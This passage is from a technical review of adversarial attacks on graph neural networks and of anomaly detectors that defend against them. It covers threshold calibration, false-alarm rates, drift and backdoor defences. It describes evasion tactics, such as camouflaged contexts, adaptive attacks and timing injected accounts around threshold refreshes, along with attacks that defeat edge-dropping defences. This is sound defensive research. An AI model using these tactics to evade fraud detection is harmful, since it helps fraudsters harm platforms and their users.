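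He and colleagues plot these distributions but don't report a distance between them or a detection rate. Individual nodes can also change while the distribution stays the same, for example if one node's cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and another's rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a definition of an unnoticeable attack should apply to single nodes, whereas most existing definitions compare whole graphs.

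He and colleagues attribute the small shift to the small scale of their changes, but the privacy noise probably also contributes. Their default privacy setting guarantees that any report is at most 1% more likely to come from one user than from another, whatever their true features. If they computed homophily from these reports, which are all the server has, even honest neighbours would show little agreement for an attack to disturb. More noise also made the attack stronger. In one comparison, the attack lowered accuracy by an average of 8.4% at the default setting, but by 3% with much less noise. The result is therefore a warning mainly for private systems, and weaker evidence about graphs with accurate features.

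### How detection falls as the context improves

Bayram and Cordy measured how CB-RBM's detection rate changes as an attacker's context becomes more convincing. They mixed a context that reveals the attacker with one that camouflages them, and increased the camouflaging share from 0 to 1. They kept the threshold at the level set for 5% false alarms.

| Camouflaging share | TPR, Ethereum wallets | TPR, Reddit |
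|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 63% |
| 1 | 4% | 11% |

Detection falls below 50% when the share of camouflaging context reaches about 0.56 on the wallet graph and 0.58 on Reddit. On the wallet graph, the revealing context is the phishing wallets' own, and the camouflaging context is the average for honest wallets. Raising the camouflaging share from 0 to 0.5 lowers detection there by 10 percentage points, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers detection by another 52. At a share of 1, 96% of attackers raise no alarm, compared with 95% of honest wallets, so the absence of an alarm does not indicate whether a wallet is honest.

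In the Reddit column, by contrast, the camouflaging context is the banned users' own, so the 11% is the detection rate already given for these users. The revealing context is, unexpectedly, the honest average, which the detector flags every time. A likely reason is that many of Reddit's features are centred on zero, so averaging many honest contexts cancels much of their content, and CB-RBM gives a node with an empty context a score of zero.

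Bayram and Cordy swapped features and contexts between nodes, and their results support this explanation. On Reddit, the combined score (detection multiplied by stability under drift) was 0.63 for attackers given the contexts of real honest nodes instead of an average, compared with 0.92 for attackers with random contexts. The detector still caught many of the attackers with honest contexts, but far from all. On the wallet graph, attackers with honest contexts scored 0.11, barely above the 0.08 for honest nodes in their own contexts, so an honest context was enough to hide almost any wallet.

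The mixing experiment sets the context directly instead of searching for neighbours that would produce it, so it shows how the detector responds to a better disguise but not how hard that disguise is to obtain.

Bayram and Cordy also tested an attacker with full access to the detector's weights, who could shift every feature and context value by up to a fixed limit. On the wallet graph, the AUROC fell from 0.90 at a limit of 0.01 to 0.66 at a limit of 0.5. On Reddit it was 0.42 at a limit of 0.1 and 0.07 at 0.5, so at the larger limit attackers almost always looked less suspicious than honest users. A defender could flag unusually high scores as well, but an attacker with this access could aim for a typical score instead.

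This test gives the attacker more power than Bayram and Cordy's main threat model, in which attackers cannot edit their neighbours' features. The combined score also depended on how the detector built the context. On the wallet graph, the score under this attack was 0.33 when the context was the mean of the neighbours' features and 0.15 when it was their maximum.

### Testing a defence against attackers who know it

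Most published tests use attacks designed for an undefended model. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) reviewed 49 defences and tested seven of them, including Jaccard pruning and GNNGuard, against adaptive attacks. They chose the seven before running any experiments and tuned each one to improve its robustness. Their attackers knew the model, its parameters, the data and the defence.

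They measured robustness as the area under a curve of accuracy against the number of changed edges. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a features-only classifier, since a defender could always use one instead. These areas were 40% smaller on average under adaptive attacks than under ordinary ones, which does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points. The reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Against attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than a plain GCN.

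The adaptive attacks on GNNGuard deleted edges unusually often. A deletion adds no dissimilar neighbour, so a similarity check has less to detect than when an edge is added. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that attacks tailored to one defence often worked against others. They published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but warned that passing it does not replace testing each defence with an attack designed for it.

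Nearly all of this evidence comes from two small citation graphs, Cora ML and Citeseer. Later work has not overturned the criticism of defences that rely on a fixed rule. *GPromptShield* (2026) repeats that attackers can easily defeat them by preserving the property the defence checks. The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues re-evaluates widely used gray-box attacks, so it doesn't show how these defences would perform against adaptive attacks.

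GOOD-AT, a learned detector from Li and colleagues, has done better. It attacks a clean copy of the graph, trains several small classifiers to tell the added edges from the original ones, and deletes any edge that at least one of them flags. With 15% of Cora's edges changed, it classified nodes with 81.6% accuracy under an ordinary attack, compared with 66.4% for a plain GCN. Its accuracy was 76.5% and 78.6% under two adaptive attacks.

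GOOD-AT therefore kept most of its advantage, although Li and colleagues designed the adaptive attacks themselves, and someone else might find stronger ones. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because elsewhere they report 76.8% for GOOD-AT with 20 classifiers against the ordinary attack on Cora at the same strength, which is about as low as the adaptive results.

### What it costs to stay unnoticed

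A defender can reply that a detector is useful even if attackers evade it, because evasion forces them to do less damage or put in more effort. Li and colleagues' results support the first part of this reply. One of their adaptive attacks used only edges that GOOD-AT didn't flag, so the classifier worked as a plain GCN. Accuracy fell from about 85% on clean data to 76.5%, compared with 66.4% when the attacker ignored the detector. Avoiding detection therefore removed more than half of the damage.

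Li and colleagues hypothesise, but do not prove, that this trade-off holds in general against an ideal detector. In their results, attacks lose much less effectiveness when evading simpler checks. They tested a plain GCN on Cora against attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues had designed for particular defences. The table uses the area above the features-only classifier, where 0.61 means no damage and lower values mean more damage.

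| Defence the attack was designed for | Plain GCN, evasion | Plain GCN, poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Jaccard pruning | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| GNNGuard | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Designing an attack to pass Jaccard pruning barely reduced the damage it did. Designing one to pass GNNGuard reduced the damage by over 40% in evasion attacks but only about 11% in poisoning attacks. A defender can't assume that all agreement checks weaken such attacks by a similar amount.

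Chen and colleagues also found that preserving homophily made injection attacks slightly weaker against undefended models. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) still describes combining a strong attack with preserved homophily as a challenge. But an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place may gain from preserving homophily. Averaged over all the models Chen and colleagues tested, it made the attack stronger in 29 of 30 comparisons and made no difference in the other.

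The only evidence on how long an attack takes to develop comes from researchers' own work. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to develop a first working attack on Jaccard pruning, and three days to develop one on a defence that replaces the graph with a low-rank approximation. They had full knowledge of both defences, which a real attacker is unlikely to have.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that real attackers may not be able to rewrite any edge they like, although many published attacks assume they can. That limit doesn't prevent injection attacks. Chen and colleagues' attacker also had no access to the classifier, and He and colleagues' attacker knew nothing about the targets' features or neighbours.

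Injection attackers still need convincing accounts and real users who will accept their links. Bayram and Cordy assume that nobody can fabricate authentic interaction history at scale, but they don't measure what it would cost. He et al. link every target to a fake user, although in practice some users would refuse the link. A defender who relies on these obstacles has to estimate how large they are on their own platform, starting with the price of an established account and how often users accept links from strangers.

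## Setting the threshold and working out what an alarm is worth

An agreement score produces alarms only once the defender sets a threshold, usually without confirmed attacks to test it on. Nodes that are probably honest are enough to control the FPR, but not to measure how many attacks the detector catches. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a pool of nodes presumed honest.
2. Hold out part of the pool as a calibration set and fit the detector on the rest.
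3. Choose an FPR and set the threshold that flags this share of the calibration set.
4. Measure the FPR separately by number of neighbours, by class and by account age.
5. Recalibrate on a schedule, because the graph changes.

### The pool and the calibration set

In a payment network, the pool could contain every account that went unreported for its first 90 days. A longer wait exposes more fraudsters, but accounts younger than the waiting period can't be in the pool, so calibration doesn't measure their false positive rate.

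The calibration set has to be separate from the training set because a detector usually gives better scores to honest nodes it was trained on than to other honest nodes. A threshold based on training nodes would cause too many false alarms. Bayram and Cordy hold out 10% of the pool, which is about 15,200 wallets on their Ethereum graph and 1,060 users on Reddit.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe what such a set can guarantee. With n calibration nodes, a new node's p-value is

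p = (1 + number of calibration nodes with an equal or lower agreement score) / (n + 1)

If honest new nodes come from the same distribution as the calibration nodes, flagging every node with p at or below 5% gives an FPR of at most 5%, averaged over the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. For a single set, the actual FPR follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1) times the target FPR, rounded down. The table gives the range that contains the actual FPR 90% of the time.

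| Calibration nodes | Target 5% | Target 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0–8.9% | No alarms possible |
| 1,061 | 3.9–6.1% | 0.19–0.86% |
| 15,235 | 4.7–5.3% | 0.41–0.60% |

With 100 calibration nodes, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.99%, so no node can ever meet a target of 0.5%.

These ranges assume independent nodes, but linked nodes affect each other's scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) mentions guarantees that allow for this dependence, but they require a random split of the graph. A deployed detector mostly scores nodes that appeared after calibration, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

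### How many of the alarms are right

The Ethereum graph has 153,477 wallets, of which 1,127 have a phishing label. At an FPR of 5%, a detector flags about 7,618 of the 152,350 honest wallets. The number of correct alarms depends on the TPR.

| FPR | TPR | Honest wallets flagged | Phishing wallets flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.8% | 7,618 | 1,091 | 12.5% |
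| 5% | 66% | 7,618 | 744 | 8.9% |
| 0.5% | 96.8% | 762 | 1,091 | 59% |

There are 135 honest wallets for every phishing wallet, so an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if the true positive rate is more than 135 times the false positive rate. Even if the detector catches every phishing wallet, its false positive rate must be below 0.74%.

Both TPRs come from Bayram and Cordy's experiments with simulated attacks. The 96.8% is for Relation Camouflage, in which the attacker links to well-connected honest wallets. The 66% is from the start of the experiment that mixed contexts, when the phishing wallets still had their own neighbourhoods, so it is the better guide to phishing wallets already in the graph.

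The last row is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally lowers the TPR too. If the TPR fell to 40%, 37% of the alarms would be right and the detector would miss 676 phishing wallets.

The share of phishing wallets in a dataset also depends on the collection method. *DiT-SGCR* (2025) describes a larger Ethereum graph with 1,165 phishing wallets among 2,973,489. At an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 96.8%, only one alarm in 133 would be correct on that graph. Even this graph probably overstates the share of reported phishing wallets across Ethereum, because its collectors started from known phishing wallets and followed links two steps outwards. But both graphs count unreported phishing wallets as honest, so some of the "false" alarms are correct.

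In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about detecting computer intrusions. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still lacks a clear understanding of how low the false alarm rate has to be.

The workload also depends on how often the detector runs. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives an example in which data arrives every ten seconds, so an FPR of 0.1% means a false alarm about every three hours. If the defender rescores a wallet graph every day, the detector will flag many of the same honest wallets each time, so the number of new alarms per day is a better measure of the workload.

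A defender can also choose q, the tolerable share of alarms that are false, and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m tested nodes by p-value, finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most k × q/m, and flags the k nodes with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false alarms at or below q, again on average over calibration sets and for independent honest nodes.

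The procedure needs a large calibration set when attacks are rare. Suppose the defender tests all 153,477 wallets and accepts 10% false alarms. With 15,235 calibration wallets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/15,236, so the procedure flags either no wallets or at least 101. With 1,061 calibration wallets, it would flag either none or at least 1,446, more than the number of phishing wallets in the graph. *Beyond Validity* (2026) examines this limit for a detector that separates anomalies from normal cases perfectly. Every anomaly then has a p-value of 1/(n + 1), where n is the size of the calibration set, and whether that is low enough depends on n and on how common anomalies are.

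### Why one threshold over-flags nodes with few neighbours

Many agreement scores are averages over a node's neighbours, so they vary more when the node has few neighbours. *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (2024) finds the same effect inside GNNs, where plain averaging makes the representations of nodes with few neighbours more variable.

Suppose honest neighbours have an average similarity of 0.3 to a node, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The node's score is its average similarity to its neighbours. A third of the honest nodes have one neighbour, a third have four and a third have 25. If scores are normally distributed and neighbours are independent, a single threshold of 0.08 gives an overall FPR of 5%. The table compares this threshold with separate thresholds that give each group an FPR of 5%. The attack lowers the average score from 0.3 to 0.2 in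 every group.

| Neighbours | Standard deviation of scores | FPR, single threshold | TPR, single threshold | TPR, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 13.6% | 27% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.4% | 12% | 26% |
| 25 | 0.04 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 80% |

With the single threshold, nine out of ten false alarms are at nodes with one neighbour, even though honest nodes have the same average score in every group. The detector also misses nearly every attack on nodes with 25 neighbours, although a separate threshold for each group would catch most of these attacks.

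However, separate thresholds halve the TPR for nodes with one neighbour, which Ngo and colleagues found are the easiest to attack. Nodes with few neighbours may also be more likely to belong to attackers. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning on Anomaly Detection*, give the examples of cloned accounts of ordinary people and shell companies that close after a single fraud. They tested three detectors that compare nodes with their neighbours, and all three separated abnormal from normal nodes less well as the number of neighbours fell.

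The standard method for setting thresholds by group is Mondrian conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes. It compares each node only with calibration nodes from the same group. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a more general guarantee that allows a separate target for each group, as long as the groups don't overlap. A defender could therefore accept more false alarms at nodes with one neighbour to catch more attacks there.

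Each group needs enough calibration nodes of its own. A group with only 100 has the wide range of 2.0% to 8.9% from the earlier table, even if the whole calibration set is large. Splitting nodes by neighbours, class and age at once quickly produces groups that small.

Some scores can't be computed for nodes with few neighbours. *NeighborDiv* (2026) compares a node's neighbours with each other, as prox2 does, and gives a neutral score to nodes with fewer than two. In the Questions graph, only 27.7% of nodes have at least two neighbours. If the neutral score never raises an alarm and the same share of honest nodes have at least two neighbours, an overall FPR of 5% means an FPR of 18% among the nodes the detector can score.

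### New accounts and groups that an attacker can change

New accounts often have few links or none. CB-RBM scores a node by how well its features fit its neighbours' average features, and gives an account without links a score of zero. The median honest wallet scored 1,046 and an injected attacker scored 28, so an honest wallet with no links would look more suspicious than that attacker. Bayram and Cordy recommend using the score to rank cases for human review instead of blocking accounts automatically, because new honest accounts may not have enough context.

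The waiting period makes this problem hard to notice because it keeps young accounts out of the calibration set. If the links have timestamps, a defender can rebuild the graph as it was when each calibration account was one week old and score the account in that graph. This estimates the FPR for week-old accounts whose later record suggests they were honest.

Grouping by class has another weakness, because the defender usually has only predicted classes. An attack that flips the target's predicted class from A to B also moves it into class B's group, where the threshold may be more lenient. Similarly, adding links to a node can move it into the group for nodes with more neighbours. The defender can avoid both problems for existing nodes by taking their groups from an older copy of the graph. Account age is harder to fake, although an attacker can buy an old account.

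Links can also be grouped by type. *Not All Relations Are Equal* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAL, a method for detecting intrusions in graphs of computer events, such as a program reading or executing a file. In one dataset, the most common event type was about 140,000 times as frequent as the rarest. RECAL converts each event's error into a percentile among harmless events of the same type, then combines the percentiles for each node.

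Removing the steps that calibrate and combine these errors raised the false positive rate from 0.0004% to 0.358% on one dataset, from 0.004% to 0.084% on another and from 0.002% to 0.013% on a third. Adjusting only for each type's mean and variance was also much worse than using percentiles. These false positive rates are probably too low, because they use the threshold that worked best on the test data, and a defender can't know that threshold in advance.

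### What moves a fixed threshold

Bayram and Cordy measured how CB-RBM's FPR changes when the graph changes but the model and the 5% threshold stay fixed. Their feature drift makes small random changes to every node's features over 20 steps. The other tests add a further change to this drift. "Independent drift" also changes each node in a way its neighbours don't share, and tests that add edges place them between nodes that already have a neighbour in common.

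| Change after calibration | FPR, wallets | FPR, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature drift | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| With independent drift | 6.2% | 13.2% |
| With 10% more edges | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| With 30% more edges | 24.7% | 24.6% |
| With 50% more edges | 37.3% | 34.6% |
| With 10% of edges rewired at random | 20.4% | 31.7% |

Feature drift alone has little effect, partly because a node and its neighbours drift together and so still match. Even so, the rise in FPR from 5% to 6.1% means nearly 1,700 more false alarms on the wallet graph. New links raise the FPR much more, to 37.3%. At that rate and a TPR of 96.8%, the detector would flag about 56,800 honest wallets, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right.

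Real growth on Ethereum did not have this effect. Bayram and Cordy also trained and calibrated the detector on transactions through 2017, then tested it on the graph at the end of each quarter of 2018. The FPR fell from 5.0% to 3.5% in the first quarter and to 3.1% by the fourth. The real links may have formed in different places from the simulated ones, and the wallets' features also changed.

A falling FPR may mean that the threshold has become too lenient and is letting more attacks through. The detector still caught every attack in the 2018 test, but these were Isolated Injections, which are among the easiest to detect, so the test doesn't show whether it still catches better-disguised attackers.

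### Fraudsters in the pool

A pool of unreported accounts usually contains some fraudsters. Bayram and Cordy added known fraudsters to both the training and calibration sets, then refitted everything. At the natural level of contamination, they added each available fraudster once, and at higher levels they added the same fraudsters repeatedly.

| Fraudsters in the wallet pool | FPR on honest wallets | TPR, Relation Camouflage |
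|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 80.5% |
| Natural level (0.8%) | 4.3% | 85.6% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 68.2% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 39.0% |

The TPR in the first row is well below the 96.8% in the main experiment, even though its pool is clean. This test used a separate model, trained on 80% of the honest wallets, so the TPR for this attack seems to depend heavily on the training run. The other three attacks stayed at 100%, and on Reddit the TPR for Relation Camouflage stayed between 63.5% and 70.0% at every level.

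Much of the loss on the wallet graph probably comes from the threshold, because the AUROC stayed at 0.99 while the FPR fell. The threshold always flags 5% of the calibration set, so every fraudster it flags there takes the place of an honest wallet. If the honest calibration wallets had the same FPR of 2.7%, the threshold flagged only about a quarter of the fraudsters in the 10% pool. The detector now treats the scores of the rest as normal.

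*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that outliers hidden in the calibration set lower the FPR in this way whenever they tend to look more suspicious than normal cases. On six image datasets with 5% outliers in the calibration set, a 1% target FPR gave an actual FPR of 0.4%, and a clean calibration set would have nearly doubled the detection rate.

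Deleting the most suspicious 5% of the contaminated calibration set also removes unusual clean cases, and in the same experiments it raised the FPR to 3.6%. Bashari and colleagues had the 50 most suspicious cases checked and removed only the confirmed outliers. This kept the FPR at 0.8% and raised the detection rate by 79% compared with using the contaminated set unchanged. Using the same 50 checks to build a small clean calibration set detected nothing, because 50 cases are too few for a 1% target.

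### Recalibrating while an attack is under way

Bayram and Cordy propose a refresh that needs no labels. It keeps the model's weights, re-estimates the sign corrections and sets a new threshold that flags 5% of the current nodes. This brought the FPR back to 5.0% after the edge changes above. With the refresh, the TPR for Isolated Injection was at least 91% when edges had been added, but only 76.4% on the wallet graph after random rewiring.

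The return to 5% follows by definition when all the current nodes are honest, so it doesn't show that the detector still works. GAE, a detector that flags nodes it reconstructs badly, had a combined score (detection multiplied by stability under drift) of 0.32 on the drifted wallet graph. Refreshing the threshold lowered the score to 0.01, because the new threshold removed nearly all correct alarms along with the false ones.

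The refresh is riskier when some of the current nodes belong to an attacker. Suppose a graph has 9,200 honest nodes and 800 newly injected ones, all of which look more suspicious than any honest node. The old threshold flags 460 honest nodes and all 800 attackers, so the alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6%. The refresh then sets a threshold that flags only the 500 most suspicious nodes. All 500 are attackers, but the other 300 attackers now pass as normal, and the alarm rate returns to its usual 5%.

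The jump to 12.6% doesn't by itself reveal an attack, because adding 10% more edges to the wallet graph with no attackers produced the same rate. An automatic refresh removes the rise whether or not an attack caused it.

An attacker who knows the refresh schedule could inject 500 easily created, conspicuous accounts just before a refresh, so that these use up all the alarms and better-disguised accounts pass. They could also inject many accounts that look extremely normal, which would make the new threshold flag more honest nodes than the investigators can handle. The finding that hidden outliers lower the FPR doesn't cover this second tactic, because Bashari and colleagues assume that outliers tend to look suspicious.

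A trusted older copy of the graph reduces the risk. In the example, suppose 6,000 of the honest nodes were in a copy made before the attack. The defender can score those nodes using their current features but only the links from the old copy, and set the threshold to flag 5% of them. The injected nodes then can't affect the threshold. If old and new honest nodes have similar scores, the detector again flags about 460 honest nodes and all 800 attackers.

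The same copy helps the defender find out why the scores changed. If the 6,000 old nodes score lower even with only their old links, their features have drifted. If they score lower only when the defender includes newer links, the cause is growth or an attack, and someone should check a sample of the new alarms before accepting a refresh. Running the old and new thresholds side by side makes this check easier, because the refresh would clear exactly the nodes that only the old threshold flags.

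A trusted copy of the graph becomes less useful with age. It contains no new accounts, so a threshold based on it will flag too many of them if they have fewer links than older accounts. If an attacker was already in the graph when the defender made the copy, the baseline for normal behaviour still includes that attacker.

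## Deciding whether an alarm shows an attack or ordinary structure

A node that shares its class with only two of its eight neighbours is rare in some graphs and common in others. If each neighbour independently had an 80% chance of sharing the node's class, roughly as in Cora, about 0.12% of honest nodes with eight neighbours would have two or fewer in their own class. If the chance were 13%, as in the Snap Patents sample, 93% would.

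Even on a homophilous graph, the 0.12% estimate is too low because honest nodes differ in how likely they are to agree with their neighbours. Suppose 90% of nodes form 85% of their links within their class and the other 10% form only 35%. The average is still 80%, but 4.3% of nodes with eight neighbours would have two or fewer in their own class, instead of 0.12%.

Real graphs can contain both homophilous and heterophilous nodes. *Node-wise Filtering in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports this mix in Cora and Citeseer, and *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) reports it in the social network Pokec. In *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, Loveland, Heimann and colleagues (2023) generated artificial graphs from a single overall level of homophily. Each node's homophily stayed close to that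 level, so they had to give some nodes a random level of their own to cover the full range.

Honest nodes in the minority also tend to get wrong labels. For a one-layer linear GNN with two classes, Loveland and colleagues derive the scores of a node's true class and the other class:

1 + bα and −bα, where b = d / (1 + d(2h − 1))

Here d is the number of neighbours, h is the homophily of the training graph, and α is the node's own homophily minus h. With d = 8, h = 0.8 and two neighbours in its own class, the node scores 0.24 for its true class and 0.76 for the other. An unattacked node can easily have both low agreement and a wrong prediction, so the two are not separate signs of an attack.

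### Comparing with matched nodes and rewired graphs

The first check is to compare the flagged node with clean nodes that have the same class and number of neighbours. The number of neighbours matters because agreement varies more in small neighbourhoods, and class matters because some classes link outwards more than others. If one class forms 90% of its links internally and another forms 50%, then among nodes with eight neighbours, 0.002% in the first class and 14% in the second would have two or fewer neighbours of their own class. The attack may have changed the node's predicted class, so the class should come from an older copy of the graph if one exists.

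If 43 of 1,000 matched nodes agree with their neighbours as little as the flagged node does, honest nodes regularly set off this alarm. The strength of the evidence also depends on how often attacked nodes show such low agreement. If 60% of them did, low agreement would be 14 times as common among attacked nodes as among honest ones. On the graph where 93% of honest nodes show it, the same 60% would make it slight evidence against an attack. Even with a ratio of 14, an attack remains unlikely when attacks are rare.

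The defender can test whether a flagged node's links are related to its class by comparing the graph with randomly rewired copies. To make each copy, the defender repeatedly picks two edges at random and swaps endpoints between them. Every node keeps its number of links, but the links no longer depend on class or features. With seven classes that have equal numbers of edge ends, a node with eight links has two or more neighbours in its own class in about 32% of the copies. A flagged node with eight links and two neighbours in its own class therefore looks like one linked at random.

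If a flagged node looks randomly linked, the defender should check whether its matched nodes do too. If they do, the score carries no information on this graph and the defender should disregard the alarm. If the matched nodes agree with their neighbours far more than they would in the rewired graphs, the flagged node is a real exception and the defender should run the remaining checks on it. The defender can't use the rewired graphs to set the alarm threshold, because honest nodes' links aren't random.

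### Removing the recent edges

The next step is to see whether the disagreement depends on a few recent edges. Suppose the flagged node had two neighbours last month, both in its own class, and has since gained six from one other class. Its agreement has fallen from 2/2 to 2/8 in a month. A node that formed its six outside links over several years would not show such a sudden drop.

Dates are less useful in citation graphs, because all of a paper's references appear at once, when it is published. They also help little with a new account, whose links are all recent, or with an attacker who plants links and waits until they are no longer recent.

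The defender can then remove the suspicious edges and run the classifier again. With the simple classifier that averages a node with its neighbours, a class-A node with two class-A and six class-B neighbours has an A share of 3/9, so it is labelled B. Removing the edges to the six class-B neighbours returns the label to A.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing six of the eight edges at random would also restore the label 46% of the time. An honest node with the same neighbours would give the same results. The test identifies the links that the prediction depends on, which are the ones worth investigating, but it can't show that they are fake. The test is more informative if the defender repeats it on matched clean nodes and finds that their labels rarely change.

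If the label doesn't change, the suspicious edges don't determine it. The alarm may be harmless, or the attack may be in the node's features or in the classifier's training data.

### Dropping edges at random to find backdoors

Edge removal has a clearer target in a backdoor attack, because a single trigger can determine the label. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* proposes a defence, *RIGBD*, that uses this. RIGBD first trains a classifier on the poisoned graph so that the classifier learns the backdoor.

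One test removes each neighbour in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. It works when one edge connects the trigger to its target but fails when there are two, because removing either edge leaves the trigger connected. It is also slow, taking 42.56 seconds on OGB-arxiv compared with 0.09 seconds for RIGBD.

RIGBD instead drops every edge in the graph with probability β, usually 0.5, and repeats this K times. A node's score is the total change in its prediction:

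s = Σₖ D(p‖pₖ)

where D is the KL divergence, p is the node's prediction on the full graph and pₖ is its prediction in round k. With β = 0.5 and K = 20, a trigger with one edge is disconnected in about ten rounds. A trigger with two edges is disconnected in about five, and the chance that it stays connected throughout is only 0.3%.

In this test, each layer of the classifier averages over a node's neighbours but not the node itself. Otherwise, dropping edges would give the node's own features more weight, which could change the prediction for an unattacked node.

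This makes the test depend less on homophily than an agreement score does. A clean node whose neighbours all belong to other classes can still have a stable prediction, as long as no single neighbour determines it. The table gives average scores under the UGBA attack with K = 10. Clean nodes with one, two and three neighbours are averaged separately, and the table shows the highest of the three averages. Wisconsin, Cornell and Texas are small heterophilous graphs of university web pages.

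| Graph | Clean nodes with few neighbours, highest average | Backdoored nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.66 | 12.70 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.79 | 10.67 |
| Wisconsin | 1.94 | 6.08 |
| Cornell | 1.33 | 5.16 |
| Texas | 1.48 | 4.10 |

Backdoored nodes score at least 19 times as high as these clean nodes on Cora, but only about three times as high on Wisconsin and Texas. These are averages, so the scores of individual nodes may overlap.

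On the three heterophilous graphs, clean nodes with one neighbour score lowest. On Wisconsin they average 0.64, about a third of the average for nodes with two neighbours. This is probably because RIGBD puts a node's edges back when a round would remove all of them, so a node with one neighbour never loses it. For the same reason, RIGBD would miss a backdoored node whose only link is to the trigger.

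Random dropping is also a poor test for an ordinary structural attack that uses many edges. The node in the earlier example has two class-A and six class-B neighbours. If the classifier counts only neighbours, dropping each edge with probability 0.5 leaves a class-A majority in only 3.5% of rounds, so the defender has to remove the suspicious edges together.

RIGBD fails against SPEAR because SPEAR hides its trigger in the target's own features, which leaves no trigger edge to drop. Pan, Chen and colleagues found that dropping edges changed the predictions of SPEAR's targets no more than those of clean nodes. With RIGBD in place, the attack still succeeded on 62% of test nodes carrying the trigger on Cora, 90% on Pubmed, 97% on OGB-arxiv and 99.99% on Flickr. A prediction that stays stable when edges are dropped is therefore no evidence against a feature attack. On OGB-arxiv, where SPEAR's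 targets have very low feature agreement with their neighbours, the cosine similarity between a node's features and its neighbours' would be the better check.

### Features, other targets and the origin of the edges

The next comparison is between the GNN and a classifier that uses only node features. If the features-only classifier confidently predicts the node's old class and the GNN predicts a new one, the links caused the difference. They may still be genuine links that correct for misleading features. If both classifiers predict the new class, the change can be explained without fake links.

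The defender should then look for the same pattern at other nodes. Attackers often want the same wrong label for many targets or reuse the same accounts. Several flagged nodes that moved to one class in the same week, through the same neighbours, are much harder to explain as ordinary structure than one such node. The defender can use the two-sample test from Zhang and colleagues to check whether a suspected group as a whole differs from clean nodes. Finding no pattern doesn't rule out an attack, because the attacker may have only one target. A legitimate event, such as a conference that brings two fields together, can also produce a pattern.

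RIGBD uses shared labels to set its threshold. It sorts the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the highest-scoring node as the attacker's class. It then flags nodes in order until it reaches two in a row with other labels. On an unattacked graph with seven equally common classes, this flags one or two nodes on average if the scores are unrelated to class.

This rule could flag many clean nodes when the classes are unequal. If 95% of the labelled nodes belong to one class and the highest-scoring node is one of them, the same calculation gives about 420 flagged nodes, all clean. A defender working with fraud data should instead use a threshold taken from clean nodes.

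The last check is to trace where the edges came from, and it is the only one that can show tampering directly. For a citation graph, the defender can compare the edges with each paper's printed reference list. A platform can look up which account created each link, from which device, and whether the other user accepted it. In a payment network, the direction of an edge matters because anyone can send a payment to a victim, but sending one from the victim requires access to the victim's account.

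This check takes the most work, so it makes sense to do it after the others have narrowed down the edges. When the records are missing, the defender often has to settle for a probable explanation.

### Alarms caused by missing context

Bayram and Cordy swapped features and contexts between nodes, and one combination paired honest features with a random context. CB-RBM's combined score for these nodes was 0.942 on the wallet graph and 0.929 on Reddit, nearly the same as for attackers' features with random contexts. The score is detection multiplied by stability, and stability can't exceed 1, so the detector flagged at least 94.2% of these wallets and 92.9% of these Reddit users.

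An alarm from CB-RBM therefore mainly means that a node lacks the kind of context honest nodes have. A newly injected attack account lacks this context, and an honest new user's account may lack it too. In the Feature Camouflage attack, a node has honest features and a random context. An honest newcomer whose first few links happen to look random gives the detector the same kind of input, so no threshold can separate the two.

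How often this happens to real newcomers is less clear. The random contexts in the test were pure noise, whereas a newcomer's context is the average of one or two real accounts, which may look more normal to the detector.

### When the new label is correct

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* examines when the new label, treated so far as an error caused by the attacker, is the best answer. Its simulated graphs have 1,000 nodes in two classes. Each pair of nodes has a 0.63% chance of a link if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives about as many links of each kind per node as in Cora. Each class-A neighbour therefore multiplies the odds that a node belongs to A by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2, and each class-B neighbour divides them by 4.2.

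The links of a node with three class-A neighbours and one class-B neighbour give odds of about 18 to 1 that it belongs to class A. The node's features also affect the odds, by an amount that depends on K, the distance between the two classes' average features in standard deviations. With K = 1, a typical class-A node's features raise the odds to about 29 to 1. Adding three class-B neighbours divides those odds by 74, which makes B the more probable class. With K = 3, six class-B neighbours must be added before B becomes more probable.

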